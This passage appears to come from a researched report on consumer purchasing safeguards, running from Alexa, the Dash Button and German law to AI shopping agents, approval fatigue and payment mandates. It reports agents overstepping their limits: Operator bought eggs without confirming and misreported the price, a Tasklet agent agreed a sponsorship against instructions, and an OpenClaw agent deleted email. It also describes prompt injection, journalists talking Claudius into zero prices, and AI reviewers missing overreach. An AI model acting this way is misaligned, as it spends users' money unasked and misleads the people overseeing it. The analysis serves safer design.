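Alexa+, the current version of the assistant, can hold a longer conversation and has changed two of the six steps. The first is the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Customers can then make further requests without repeating the wake word. After one exchange, however, the next thing somebody says in the room can reach Alexa without passing the wake-word test that the two research teams measured.

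The second is the confirmation. In Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*, "Order [item]" puts a product in the cart, and the customer then follows prompts to buy it. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Buy [item] now" as a phrase customers can use and does not mention a confirmation, though Alexa may still ask for one. Customers with an Echo Show, which has a screen, can at least look at the product page before buying.

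The main settings are currently as follows.

| Setting | What applies if the account holder does nothing |
|---|---|
| Voice purchasing | On in 2017. Amazon's present instructions explain how to turn it off but do not give the default |
| Four-digit code | Off |
| Recognized voices only | Applies only if the account holder selects it |
| Follow Up Mode | On after joining Alexa+, on compatible devices |
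| Payment and delivery | The account's default card and address |

The uncertainty about the first row matters. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* tells customers to choose "No one" to disable ordering, while an Amazon holiday shopping guide tells them how to enable it, so a parent with a new speaker should check the setting.

Amazon announced in May 2026 that Alexa+ customers completed purchases on Echo Show devices at three times the rate of customers using the original Alexa. Better product pages and easier conversation could explain the whole difference. Amazon did not report how many of the purchases customers canceled or returned, which would be the best indicator of mistaken orders.

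Some purchases now happen when nobody is talking to Alexa. In May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus as the assistant in its app and on its website. Its Auto Buy feature lets a customer choose a product and a target price, and orders the product when the price drops to that level. When Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* tested the feature under Rufus, the customer had to confirm the pricing details and tick a box labeled "Auto Buy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, Rufus checked the price every 30 minutes and kept a request active for up to six months.

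Auto Buy's authorization lasts far longer than Apple's 15-minute window, but it is much safer. If a customer asks for a face cream at $75, the permission covers only that product at that price, and it expires. A child with the tablet cannot use it to buy anything else. The main risk is that the customer forgets the request. Someone who sets a price in January and buys the cream elsewhere in March could get a second jar in June. Amazon sends a notice when it places the order and allows 24 hours to cancel, which is more time than Neitzel had.

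Amazon is more cautious with some features than with others. Scheduled Actions can add pet food to the cart every month, for example, but the customer still has to review the order and check out. Buy for Me completes the whole purchase from another retailer, using the customer's main address and card. Alexa+ can also book tickets, rides and restaurant tables. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* says the provider emails the customer a confirmation after the booking. The customer has to take any problem to that provider, which makes a mistaken booking harder to undo than a mistaken Amazon order.

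### The Dash Button

Amazon's simplest ordering device, the Dash Button, took orders by touch, so it could not mishear a customer. Amazon introduced it in 2015 as a small plastic button with a brand's logo on it, such as a laundry detergent's. The customer connected it to Wi-Fi, chose a product in Amazon's app and stuck the button to the washing machine. After that, one press ordered another pack.

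The button had no screen or speaker, so it could not show a price or ask for confirmation, and it could not tell a parent from a toddler. To prevent duplicates, Amazon ignored further presses until the first order had arrived, unless the customer chose to allow multiple orders. A toddler who pressed the button 20 times would therefore order one pack of detergent. This is the reverse of an authorization window, because one purchase blocked the next ones instead of permitting them.

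The protection limited the loss but did not confirm that anyone had wanted the first pack. To catch unintended orders, Amazon relied on sending a notice to the customer's phone after the press and giving them a chance to cancel. If a $12 pack of detergent arrived in two days, a child who pressed the button again after every delivery could order 15 packs in a month, for about $180, though the household would probably notice the deliveries.

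The price was a less obvious problem. A customer saw it when setting up the button but might press the button months later. Amazon's prices change often, and the button did not show what the new pack would cost.

### The Munich ruling

This mattered in Germany, where the civil code has a special rule for online orders. Lawmakers introduced it in 2012 to stop websites that offered apparently free services and then sent a bill. Section 312j now sets two main requirements:

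- Immediately before a consumer orders, the seller must clearly display the key facts, including what the product is and its total price.
- The consumer must expressly confirm that they are agreeing to pay. If they do this by pressing a button, its label must read "zahlungspflichtig bestellen" ("order with obligation to pay") or something equally clear.

If the seller does not meet the second requirement, there is no contract and the consumer owes nothing. This is stronger than a right to a refund, because the consumer does not have to show that the purchase was a mistake.

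The consumer advice center of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia sued Amazon over the Dash Button, and in January 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled against the company. The court found that customers did not get the price and product details immediately before they ordered, and that a detergent logo did not make clear that pressing the button created an obligation to pay. Showing the details in the app did not solve this, because customers saw them at setup or after pressing the button. The court also objected to terms that let Amazon change the price or the product.

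Amazon replied that the button and its app complied with German law. It called the decision hostile to innovation and argued that customers should be able to judge for themselves whether such a service was convenient.

Amazon had a point about the typical customer, who has bought a Dash Button, installed it and chosen a detergent, and so knows that pressing it costs money. A label would tell that customer little. The requirement to show the price is easier to defend because it protects a customer who wants the detergent at $12 but not at $18, whom duplicate protection does not help. Auto Buy also separates the customer's decision from the charge by weeks or months, but the customer sets the price in advance. A spoken order comes closer to the German rule than the Dash Button did if Alexa reads out the product and the total, then waits for a "yes", although the Munich court was not asked about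 such orders.

Amazon stopped selling the buttons worldwide within a few weeks, saying that customers had moved to subscriptions, Alexa and other ways of reordering. Existing buttons stopped working that August. Amazon kept a virtual version in its app and on its website, where customers could see the price.

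## AI agents that bought without approval

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, gave OpenAI's agent Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." OpenAI had released Operator the month before to subscribers paying $200 a month. The agent operated its own web browser by reading the screen, moving a cursor and typing. A few minutes later, Fowler learned from a credit card alert that Operator had bought the eggs.

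### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Fowler reconstructed most of what happened in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. He then walked away from his computer.

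The eggs on Instacart cost $13.19. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, which brought the total to $31.43. Four cartons from Mercato would have met its minimum order for $23.96 before delivery. Operator bought the eggs without permission, and it may not have found the cheapest ones.

OpenAI said at launch that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Operator didn't ask Fowler and only reported the purchase afterwards. It gave the price as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, perhaps because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. Even if Operator had asked first, it might have quoted the same price, and Fowler would have approved the charge without knowing the real total.

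Operator was also meant to hand control back to the user whenever a site needed payment details, but this safeguard didn't help because Instacart already had Fowler's card on file. Fowler wrote that he hadn't considered this when he logged in. The mother who sued Facebook had a similar problem when her card stayed on file after a single $20 purchase.

The other safeguard, "watch mode", paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests, says watch mode applied on certain websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. It evidently didn't apply to Instacart, because Operator finished the order while Fowler was away.

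OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that other users were affected too. The cause remains unclear. Operator may have misread the request, since "I can have delivered" could imply an order, although "find" suggests only a search. But a confirmation is supposed to settle that kind of doubt, so skipping it was the more serious failure.

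### How often Operator asked

OpenAI had known before the release that Operator would sometimes fail to ask. It first tested a version without safeguards on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, including purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors, eight of which users could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery order. With only 100 requests, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and a single wrong food order is very little evidence of how often the model buys the wrong thing.

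OpenAI then tested the finished version on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed one. If that rate held for purchases, and each purchase was independent of the others, the chance of at least one unapproved purchase in ten would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Most purchases made without approval would still be ones the user wanted. Real harm usually requires the agent to make a mistake and also fail to ask. Multiplying the 13% error rate by the 8% rate of missed confirmations gives about one task in 100. The actual rate may well be higher, because an agent that misunderstands a request may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

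OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. That is close to the 92% rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, as it would be if users caught nearly every mistake they were asked about. Some users will approve a mistake without noticing it, so the real reduction was probably smaller.

The 92% figure also leaves out unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and nobody would use it.

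In May 2025, about three months after the egg purchase, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator and repeated the test. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that required it, including all of the financial transactions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't report how many financial transactions the test included. If they were one of 20 equal categories, there would have been about 30, and a model that asked in all 30 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

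The percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents, which are far more capable than these older models. But the tests are still a useful example of how to check an agent before release, whereas app stores couldn't test in advance how their customers' children would behave.

### A sponsorship in Davos

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service. Overnight, it texted people connected with the event and secured a place after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. It also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship.

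According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, this went against Heyneman's original instructions. He could not pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

The agent exceeded its instructions, but the article does not quote them, so it's hard to judge how clearly Heyneman had ruled out paying. The harm came from a promise the agent made in a conversation, so a spending limit on his credit card would have prevented a payment but not the promise or the argument that followed.

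Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, suggested letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without checking first. That would have prevented the sponsorship deal, but also the rest of the night's work, since Heyneman wanted an agent that could negotiate while he slept. For a job like this, a better rule might be to let the agent send messages but require approval before it agrees to pay anything. The software would then have to recognize a promise to pay in ordinary conversation, which is harder than recognizing a checkout page.

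### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith posted a conversation in which he asked his agent why 72 eggs had arrived at his house. He had given it a photo of a shopping list, and it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in an online cart. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that the agent first suggested it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that eggs weren't on the list, and the agent then said it had added them "without any reason".

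The account is based on Smith's screenshot, so the cause is uncertain. An important difference from Fowler's case is that Smith checked out the cart himself. The agent chose wrongly, and Smith then approved the purchase, presumably without reading every line.

An agent can follow its confirmation rule and still buy something the user didn't ask for. Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gave it. According to Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, these instructions required Operator to ask before submitting a purchase but not "before adding items to a cart". That is reasonable, because approving every item in a weekly grocery order would be tedious, but the final screen then has to draw attention to anything the user didn't ask for. The agent could compare the cart with the user's list and mark any additions, although if it had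 misread the list, it might make the same mistake again.

### Permissions that were too broad or got lost

Meta introduced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Within weeks, a user named Matt Robb reported that it had negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, agreed on a price, shared his address and arranged a pickup without him realizing anyone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) is based on his screenshots.

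Muse was selling something in this case, so it didn't charge Robb's card. Sood notes that it's unclear whether Muse overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it had already received. Meta was investigating at the time. If Robb had already given permission, it covered more than he realized, as a parent's password for a free game can.

An agent can also lose an instruction to ask for approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". It started deleting her email anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Yue said the agent lost her original instruction because her real inbox was much larger than the one she had used for testing.

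No money was involved, but the same failure could affect purchases. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software around it may drop or shorten the earlier parts. An agent may then lose an instruction such as "Ask me before you buy anything" partway through its shopping. A separate program that blocks purchases until the user approves them would still work after the agent lost the instruction.

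Until recently, agents rarely bought anything, so these few cases don't show that agents rarely buy things by mistake. At a conference in June 2026, the technology researcher Matt Maher said that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, because of security protocols, a lack of common standards and retailers that blocked outside agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Three months later, PYMNTS tested Muse on three basic errands, as reported in *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. Muse struggled with all of them, and the checkout did not go through. As agents get better at completing purchases, they will place many more unwanted orders even if their error rate stays the same.

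### Instructions planted by outsiders

The purchases described so far seem to have been the agents' own mistakes, but someone can also cause a mistake on purpose through prompt injection. An agent reads its user's request as text, just as it reads web pages, product descriptions and emails. It should follow the request and treat everything else as information, but language models don't always keep the two apart. Someone who controls a page may therefore be able to influence what an agent buys, where it buys it, or what it does with card details.

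The closest parallel is the San Diego broadcast, but the presenter did not intend to trigger purchases, and people and devices heard the same words. An attacker can write text specifically for agents and put it where people are unlikely to notice it.

OpenAI tested how often planted text led Operator to do something the user did not want. The January 2025 model was susceptible in 23% of tests and the May model in 20%. These rates are for the model without its main defense, a separate monitor that checks the screen and pauses Operator if it detects anything suspicious. The tests also covered unwanted actions in general, so they don't show how often an attacker could have caused a purchase. But the rates are too high to trust the model alone with a payment card.

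OpenAI also counts confirmations as a defense against prompt injection. They help if the agent still asks for confirmation and describes the purchase correctly, but the attacker has misled the same model that must do both. A user who sees "Buy these headphones for $80?" can refuse headphones they never wanted. But if they asked for headphones and a fake shop has fooled the agent, the request will look normal. The 92% figure comes from ordinary tasks, so it may overstate how often an agent asks during an attack.

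Bretton Auerbach, the founder of a technology startup, told CBS News that an agent with a credit card could mistake a fraudulent site for a real one. If the agent never sees the card number, it can't enter it on the fraudulent site, though it might still buy something there by other means.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent openly, through messages it is meant to read. Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small vending business, first in Anthropic's own office and then in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* reports that nearly 70 journalists could write to Claudius, and that they twice convinced it to drop all its prices to zero. Claudius had to talk to its customers, so blocking their messages was not an option. It needed to distinguish between a customer's request, which it could consider, and an owner's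 decision about prices, which only the owner could change. A shopping agent that negotiates with sellers needs to make the same distinction.

### What current agents require before paying

Operator was already supposed to ask before making the egg purchase, so OpenAI tried to make it follow that requirement more reliably, whereas Apple and Amazon had changed what their stores required before a charge. OpenAI promised Fowler "stricter confirmation requirements" and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. The model it introduced in May had extra training on when to confirm.

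ChatGPT's later agent mode has much the same rule. AARP, the US organization for older people, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent will ask permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". Users can interrupt the agent or take over the browser at any time, and it refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

Muse relies less on the shopping agent remembering to ask before it buys. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before a purchase, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer but is isolated from Muse at the system level. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval.

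If this works as Meta describes, Muse can't complete a purchase just by failing to ask, as Operator did. The protection then depends on Sentinel recognizing that an action is a purchase and that the user hasn't approved it. Whatever Meta's investigation found, Robb's experience suggests that the check for approval could fail, because what the software treated as approved apparently differed from what he thought he had allowed.

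Muse users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, which are some of the elements of a spending scope. A user who approves a single transaction authorizes far less than a parent did with Apple's 15-minute window. But Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user authorized earlier. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so reflexively.

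The payment itself can have limits too. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and cannot see the user's card details. Meta's announcement mentions a one-time card, but Stripe describes two arrangements. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses a payment method the customer has saved. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use card "scoped to the approved purchase". Stripe mentions that restriction only for the single-use card, so it may not apply to every purchase.

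After a purchase, Meta offers a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Link's protections include free returns on eligible purchases, which would help someone whose agent bought the wrong jacket.

Muse launched only for users aged 18 and over in the US. That keeps children from having their own accounts, but it doesn't stop a child who picks up a parent's unlocked phone from asking Muse to buy something. If the request for approval appears on the same phone, the child can answer that too.

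Amazon's Buy for Me orders products from other retailers. Amazon introduced it in April 2025 and was still testing it with the public that November, according to Fortune (2025). The shopper starts with a particular product, so the software has less opportunity to misinterpret the request than Operator had with "the cheapest" eggs. It can still make mistakes at checkout, such as choosing the wrong size or accepting a higher delivery charge.

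Walmart and OpenAI tried something similar in October 2025, with a button in ChatGPT that initially let customers buy one item at a time. Kahn quotes a shopping-agent executive who says OpenAI has since moved away from the feature, Instant Checkout. An agent that fills a whole cart is more useful to most grocery shoppers, but it gives them much more to check.

### How an agent differs from a child or a smart speaker

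When a child bought something in a game, usually nobody had written down what the parent allowed, so Amazon had to ask parents years later. Fowler's request to Operator was in writing, so anyone could compare "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" with the Instacart order and see that the agent had done more than he asked.

Software can make the same comparison before the charge. It could stop any purchase when the user asked the agent only to find something, or when the order includes an item that isn't on the user's list. This works best when the user has stated clear limits. If the request is "dinner for six, nothing too expensive," the software can't determine whether $180 is acceptable, so it would still have to ask.

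The comparison also needs an independent record of what the agent did. Operator reported the wrong price for the eggs, and Fowler learned the true price from his card company and Instacart. Smith's agent attributed its error to a line that wasn't on his list. An agent's account can help find a problem, but it is poor evidence of the cause or the cost.

The other difference is that an agent can read a confirmation question and answer it, which makes agents harder to control. Alexa's spoken question was a good defense against orders triggered by the television, and a confirmation screen would have caught many accidental button presses in Fortnite, but neither would reliably stop an agent. Operator's order looked to Instacart like one from Fowler, who had logged in himself.

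A shop therefore needs separate-channel approval to protect an account holder from such an agent, because another button on its checkout page isn't enough. Fowler's card company had a separate channel, the alert on his phone, which Operator couldn't touch from its browser. But the alert came only after the purchase. If the card company had asked him to approve the $31.43 first, he could have refused.

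## How carefully people read approval requests

Fowler would probably have noticed a message asking him to approve $31.43 for a dozen eggs, because he had given Operator only one errand. An agent that did all of a household's shopping might ask for approval dozens of times a week, mostly for things the household wanted. Shopping agents have completed too few purchases to show whether people would keep reading the requests. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, have a longer record.

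Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks, meaning that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accepted 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

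### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. They may well have been, but the rate doesn't prove it, because careful readers also approve nearly everything when few requests are wrong. If 1 request in 200 is wrong, a perfect reader approves 99.5% of requests. Someone who catches 30% of the wrong ones and approves everything else approves 99.85%. Someone who never looks approves 100%, half a percentage point more than the perfect reader.

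*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that checks requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go beyond its preset limits. This reviewer doesn't get tired, and it approved an even higher share of requests, 99.1% of real ones inside OpenAI. It still denied 90.3% of test cases in which Codex had gone too far.

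The rejected plans are also weaker evidence than they seem. A programmer might reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most commands carry out work the programmer has already asked for. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a request that a careful reader would refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how carefully 1,053 paid professional testers read permission requests. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

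Anthropic was about to make the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Those who had already seen 50 requests may always have clicked fastest, in which case the decline overstates the effect of fatigue. But even if people protecting their own work rejected twice as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly three quarters of them.

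A purchase request should be easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script. "Eggs, $31.43, Instacart" is much clearer, as long as the agent reports the right price.

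### Habituation to warnings

People respond less to something as it is repeated, which psychologists call *habituation*, and security researchers have studied this for years. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked online workers to dismiss as many pop-up windows as they could by pressing "Yes". After a while, the text in the window changed to an instruction to press "No", which would let them finish early. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a research review in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the team varied how many windows people saw before the change. Frequent exposure cut the share who noticed it at once to about a third.

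Some designs held people's attention better. One required the user to sweep the cursor across the message before answering, and another required them to type it out. Typing took much longer and did not get faster with practice, so the researchers recommended sweeping. Changing only the colors or contrast did not help much.

Participants in these experiments had almost nothing to lose by answering wrongly. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) therefore added a financial incentive in a study of 1,236 people. Participants built up a small bonus by answering correctly and lost all of it if they clicked through a real warning. They made fewer wrong clicks, especially when the bonus was larger, but they still habituated. Losing the bonus once also made people somewhat more careful, at least for a short time.

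This is mildly encouraging for purchases, which always involve money. But Busse's participants learned of a loss right away, whereas an account holder who approves the wrong jar of face cream may find out a week later or not at all.

Habituation can begin very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that attention to warnings fell, recovered partly overnight and then fell again. In their three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people also heeded the warnings less over time. Both declines were smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

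People may even be habituated before an agent's first request. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. It would presumably also carry over to a purchase request that looks like every other message on a phone, which is a reason to give the request a distinct look or require a different gesture.

### What people do with experience

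Many programmers stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although someone who has turned off the requests can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Stepping in also works better for code, which a programmer can often restore to an earlier version, than for shopping, where the interruption has to come before the order goes through. Fowler had left his computer by the time his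 order went through.

Others keep the requests on but write rules that skip most of them. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing, such as allowing any command that runs Python code. Unlike Apple's 15-minute window, these permissions don't expire.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving rather than from growing trust.

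In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

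Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because a reviewer who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. That argument is weak because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

The remedies proposed for workplaces don't transfer easily to a home. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, but a household has only one or two people who can approve a charge. Rotation is also suggested in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). That paper also suggests tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. A shopping app could do that by recording whether the user ever opens the details of an expensive order.

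### Preset limits and automatic review

AI companies have responded by asking for approval less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a *sandbox*, in which an agent could change files in chosen folders and connect to approved servers without asking, but needed permission to do anything further. This cut permission requests by 84%. The reduction came from no longer asking about each action inside the sandbox, so it doesn't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes. The equivalent for shopping is a spending scope, though an agent with a $50 limit can still spend all $50 on the wrong things without asking.

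OpenAI combined a sandbox with automatic review in Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

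Anthropic made automatic review the default for many Claude Code customers in August 2026. It had already compared sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so automatic review may not explain the whole difference.

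The reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer of purchases could misjudge a request like Fowler's in the same way. Anthropic says automatic review should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

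### The arithmetic of asking less often

Suppose again that five requests in 1,000 are wrong, this time for purchases. If the user sees every request and catches 30% of the wrong ones, then

5 × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5

wrong charges pass on average. Now suppose a filter shows the user only the riskiest 100 requests and lets the other 900 through. If *f* is the share of wrong charges that the filter shows, and *c* is the share of those that the user catches, the number that pass is

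5 × (1 − *f* × *c*)

These rates are illustrative, as nobody has published the real ones for purchases.

| What the user sees | Wrong charges shown (*f*) | Caught when shown (*c*) | Wrong charges that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 100% | 30% | 3.5 |
| Riskiest 100 | 80% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Riskiest 100 | 80% | 60% | 2.6 |
| Riskiest 100 | 50% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Riskiest 100 | 80% | 100% | 1.0 |
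| 100 chosen at random | 10% | 100% | 4.5 |

If people read no more carefully than before, slightly more wrong charges go through with the filter, because the user never sees the ones it misses. Selective requests reduce wrong charges only if *f* × *c* is greater than 0.30, where *f* is the share of wrong charges the filter shows the user and *c* is the share of those the user catches. If the filter shows 80% of wrong charges, the user's catch rate has to rise from 30% to above 37.5%.

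Users would probably catch a somewhat larger share of wrong charges if a filter cut their requests from 1,000 to 100. A user who spends five seconds on each of 1,000 requests spends 83 minutes in total, which is enough time to spend 50 seconds on each of 100. Wrong charges would also make up 1 in 25 of the requests they see instead of 1 in 200. Even if the number of wrong charges stayed the same, the user would face 900 fewer interruptions, which Wright would have counted in the filter's favor.

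Much depends on how well the filter chooses which actions to flag. Amazon's $20 password threshold was crude, so parents weren't asked about any of the $19.99 purchases. The fast first stage of Anthropic's reviewer did much better with code, flagging 8.5% of ordinary actions and missing only 6.6% of the 52 cases of overstepping. But those cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The test left out mistakes that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

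The calculation also assumes that the agent stops trying once the user refuses. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they refused several requests but the agent continued another way. If an agent asked once more after each refusal for much the same purchase, and the user again had a 30% chance of catching it, 91% of wrong charges would go through (1 − 0.3²). The real figure should be lower, because a user who has just refused is likely to be more alert the second time.

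### Whether fewer requests get more attention

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested several ways of asking for approval on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel errands. The agent took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven, including two purchases, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. A second saw only ten actions selected by an AI model, which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

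| | Decided everything | Model selected requests | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

The second group's filter was close to ideal, since it left out eight harmless actions and none of the unrequested ones. These participants still blocked no more than the people who saw everything. This is evidence against assuming that fewer requests automatically get more attention, though 18 requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. No real money was involved, and some participants may have approved the insurance because they thought it was a good idea.

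All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The requests were in plain language, and participants had good reason to stay suspicious because more than a third of the actions were unrequested. They would have much less reason to suspect a shopping agent that was wrong once in 200 requests.

The participants who set their own rules blocked the least. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", which left the decision for later, and most of them then approved both purchases. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Choosing "ask" was sensible given the options, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride that the task required, and "allow" would have let the agent also buy the insurance and the lounge pass. A rule permitting one airport ride up to a set fare, and no other spending, would have allowed the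 ride and stopped both extras without an approval request.

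## Signed mandates and limited payment tokens for agents

A rule that permits one airport ride up to a set fare protects the account holder only if something other than the agent enforces it. Payment companies are building ways to record such limits so that a shop, wallet or card network can check them before a charge. Google's protocol uses a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol uses a *delegated payment token*, a substitute for card details that works only within set limits.

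A hypothetical order shows how signed mandates and limited payment tokens differ. A user tells an agent to buy "running shoes under $120, size 42, by Friday". The agent finds a pair for $119, and the shop adds $8 for shipping, for a total of $127.

### What a user signs in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away.

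AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the two mandates in the current version. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the wallet that holds the card, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

If the user is present, the shoe order would go like this:

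1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the $127 total.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model in it.
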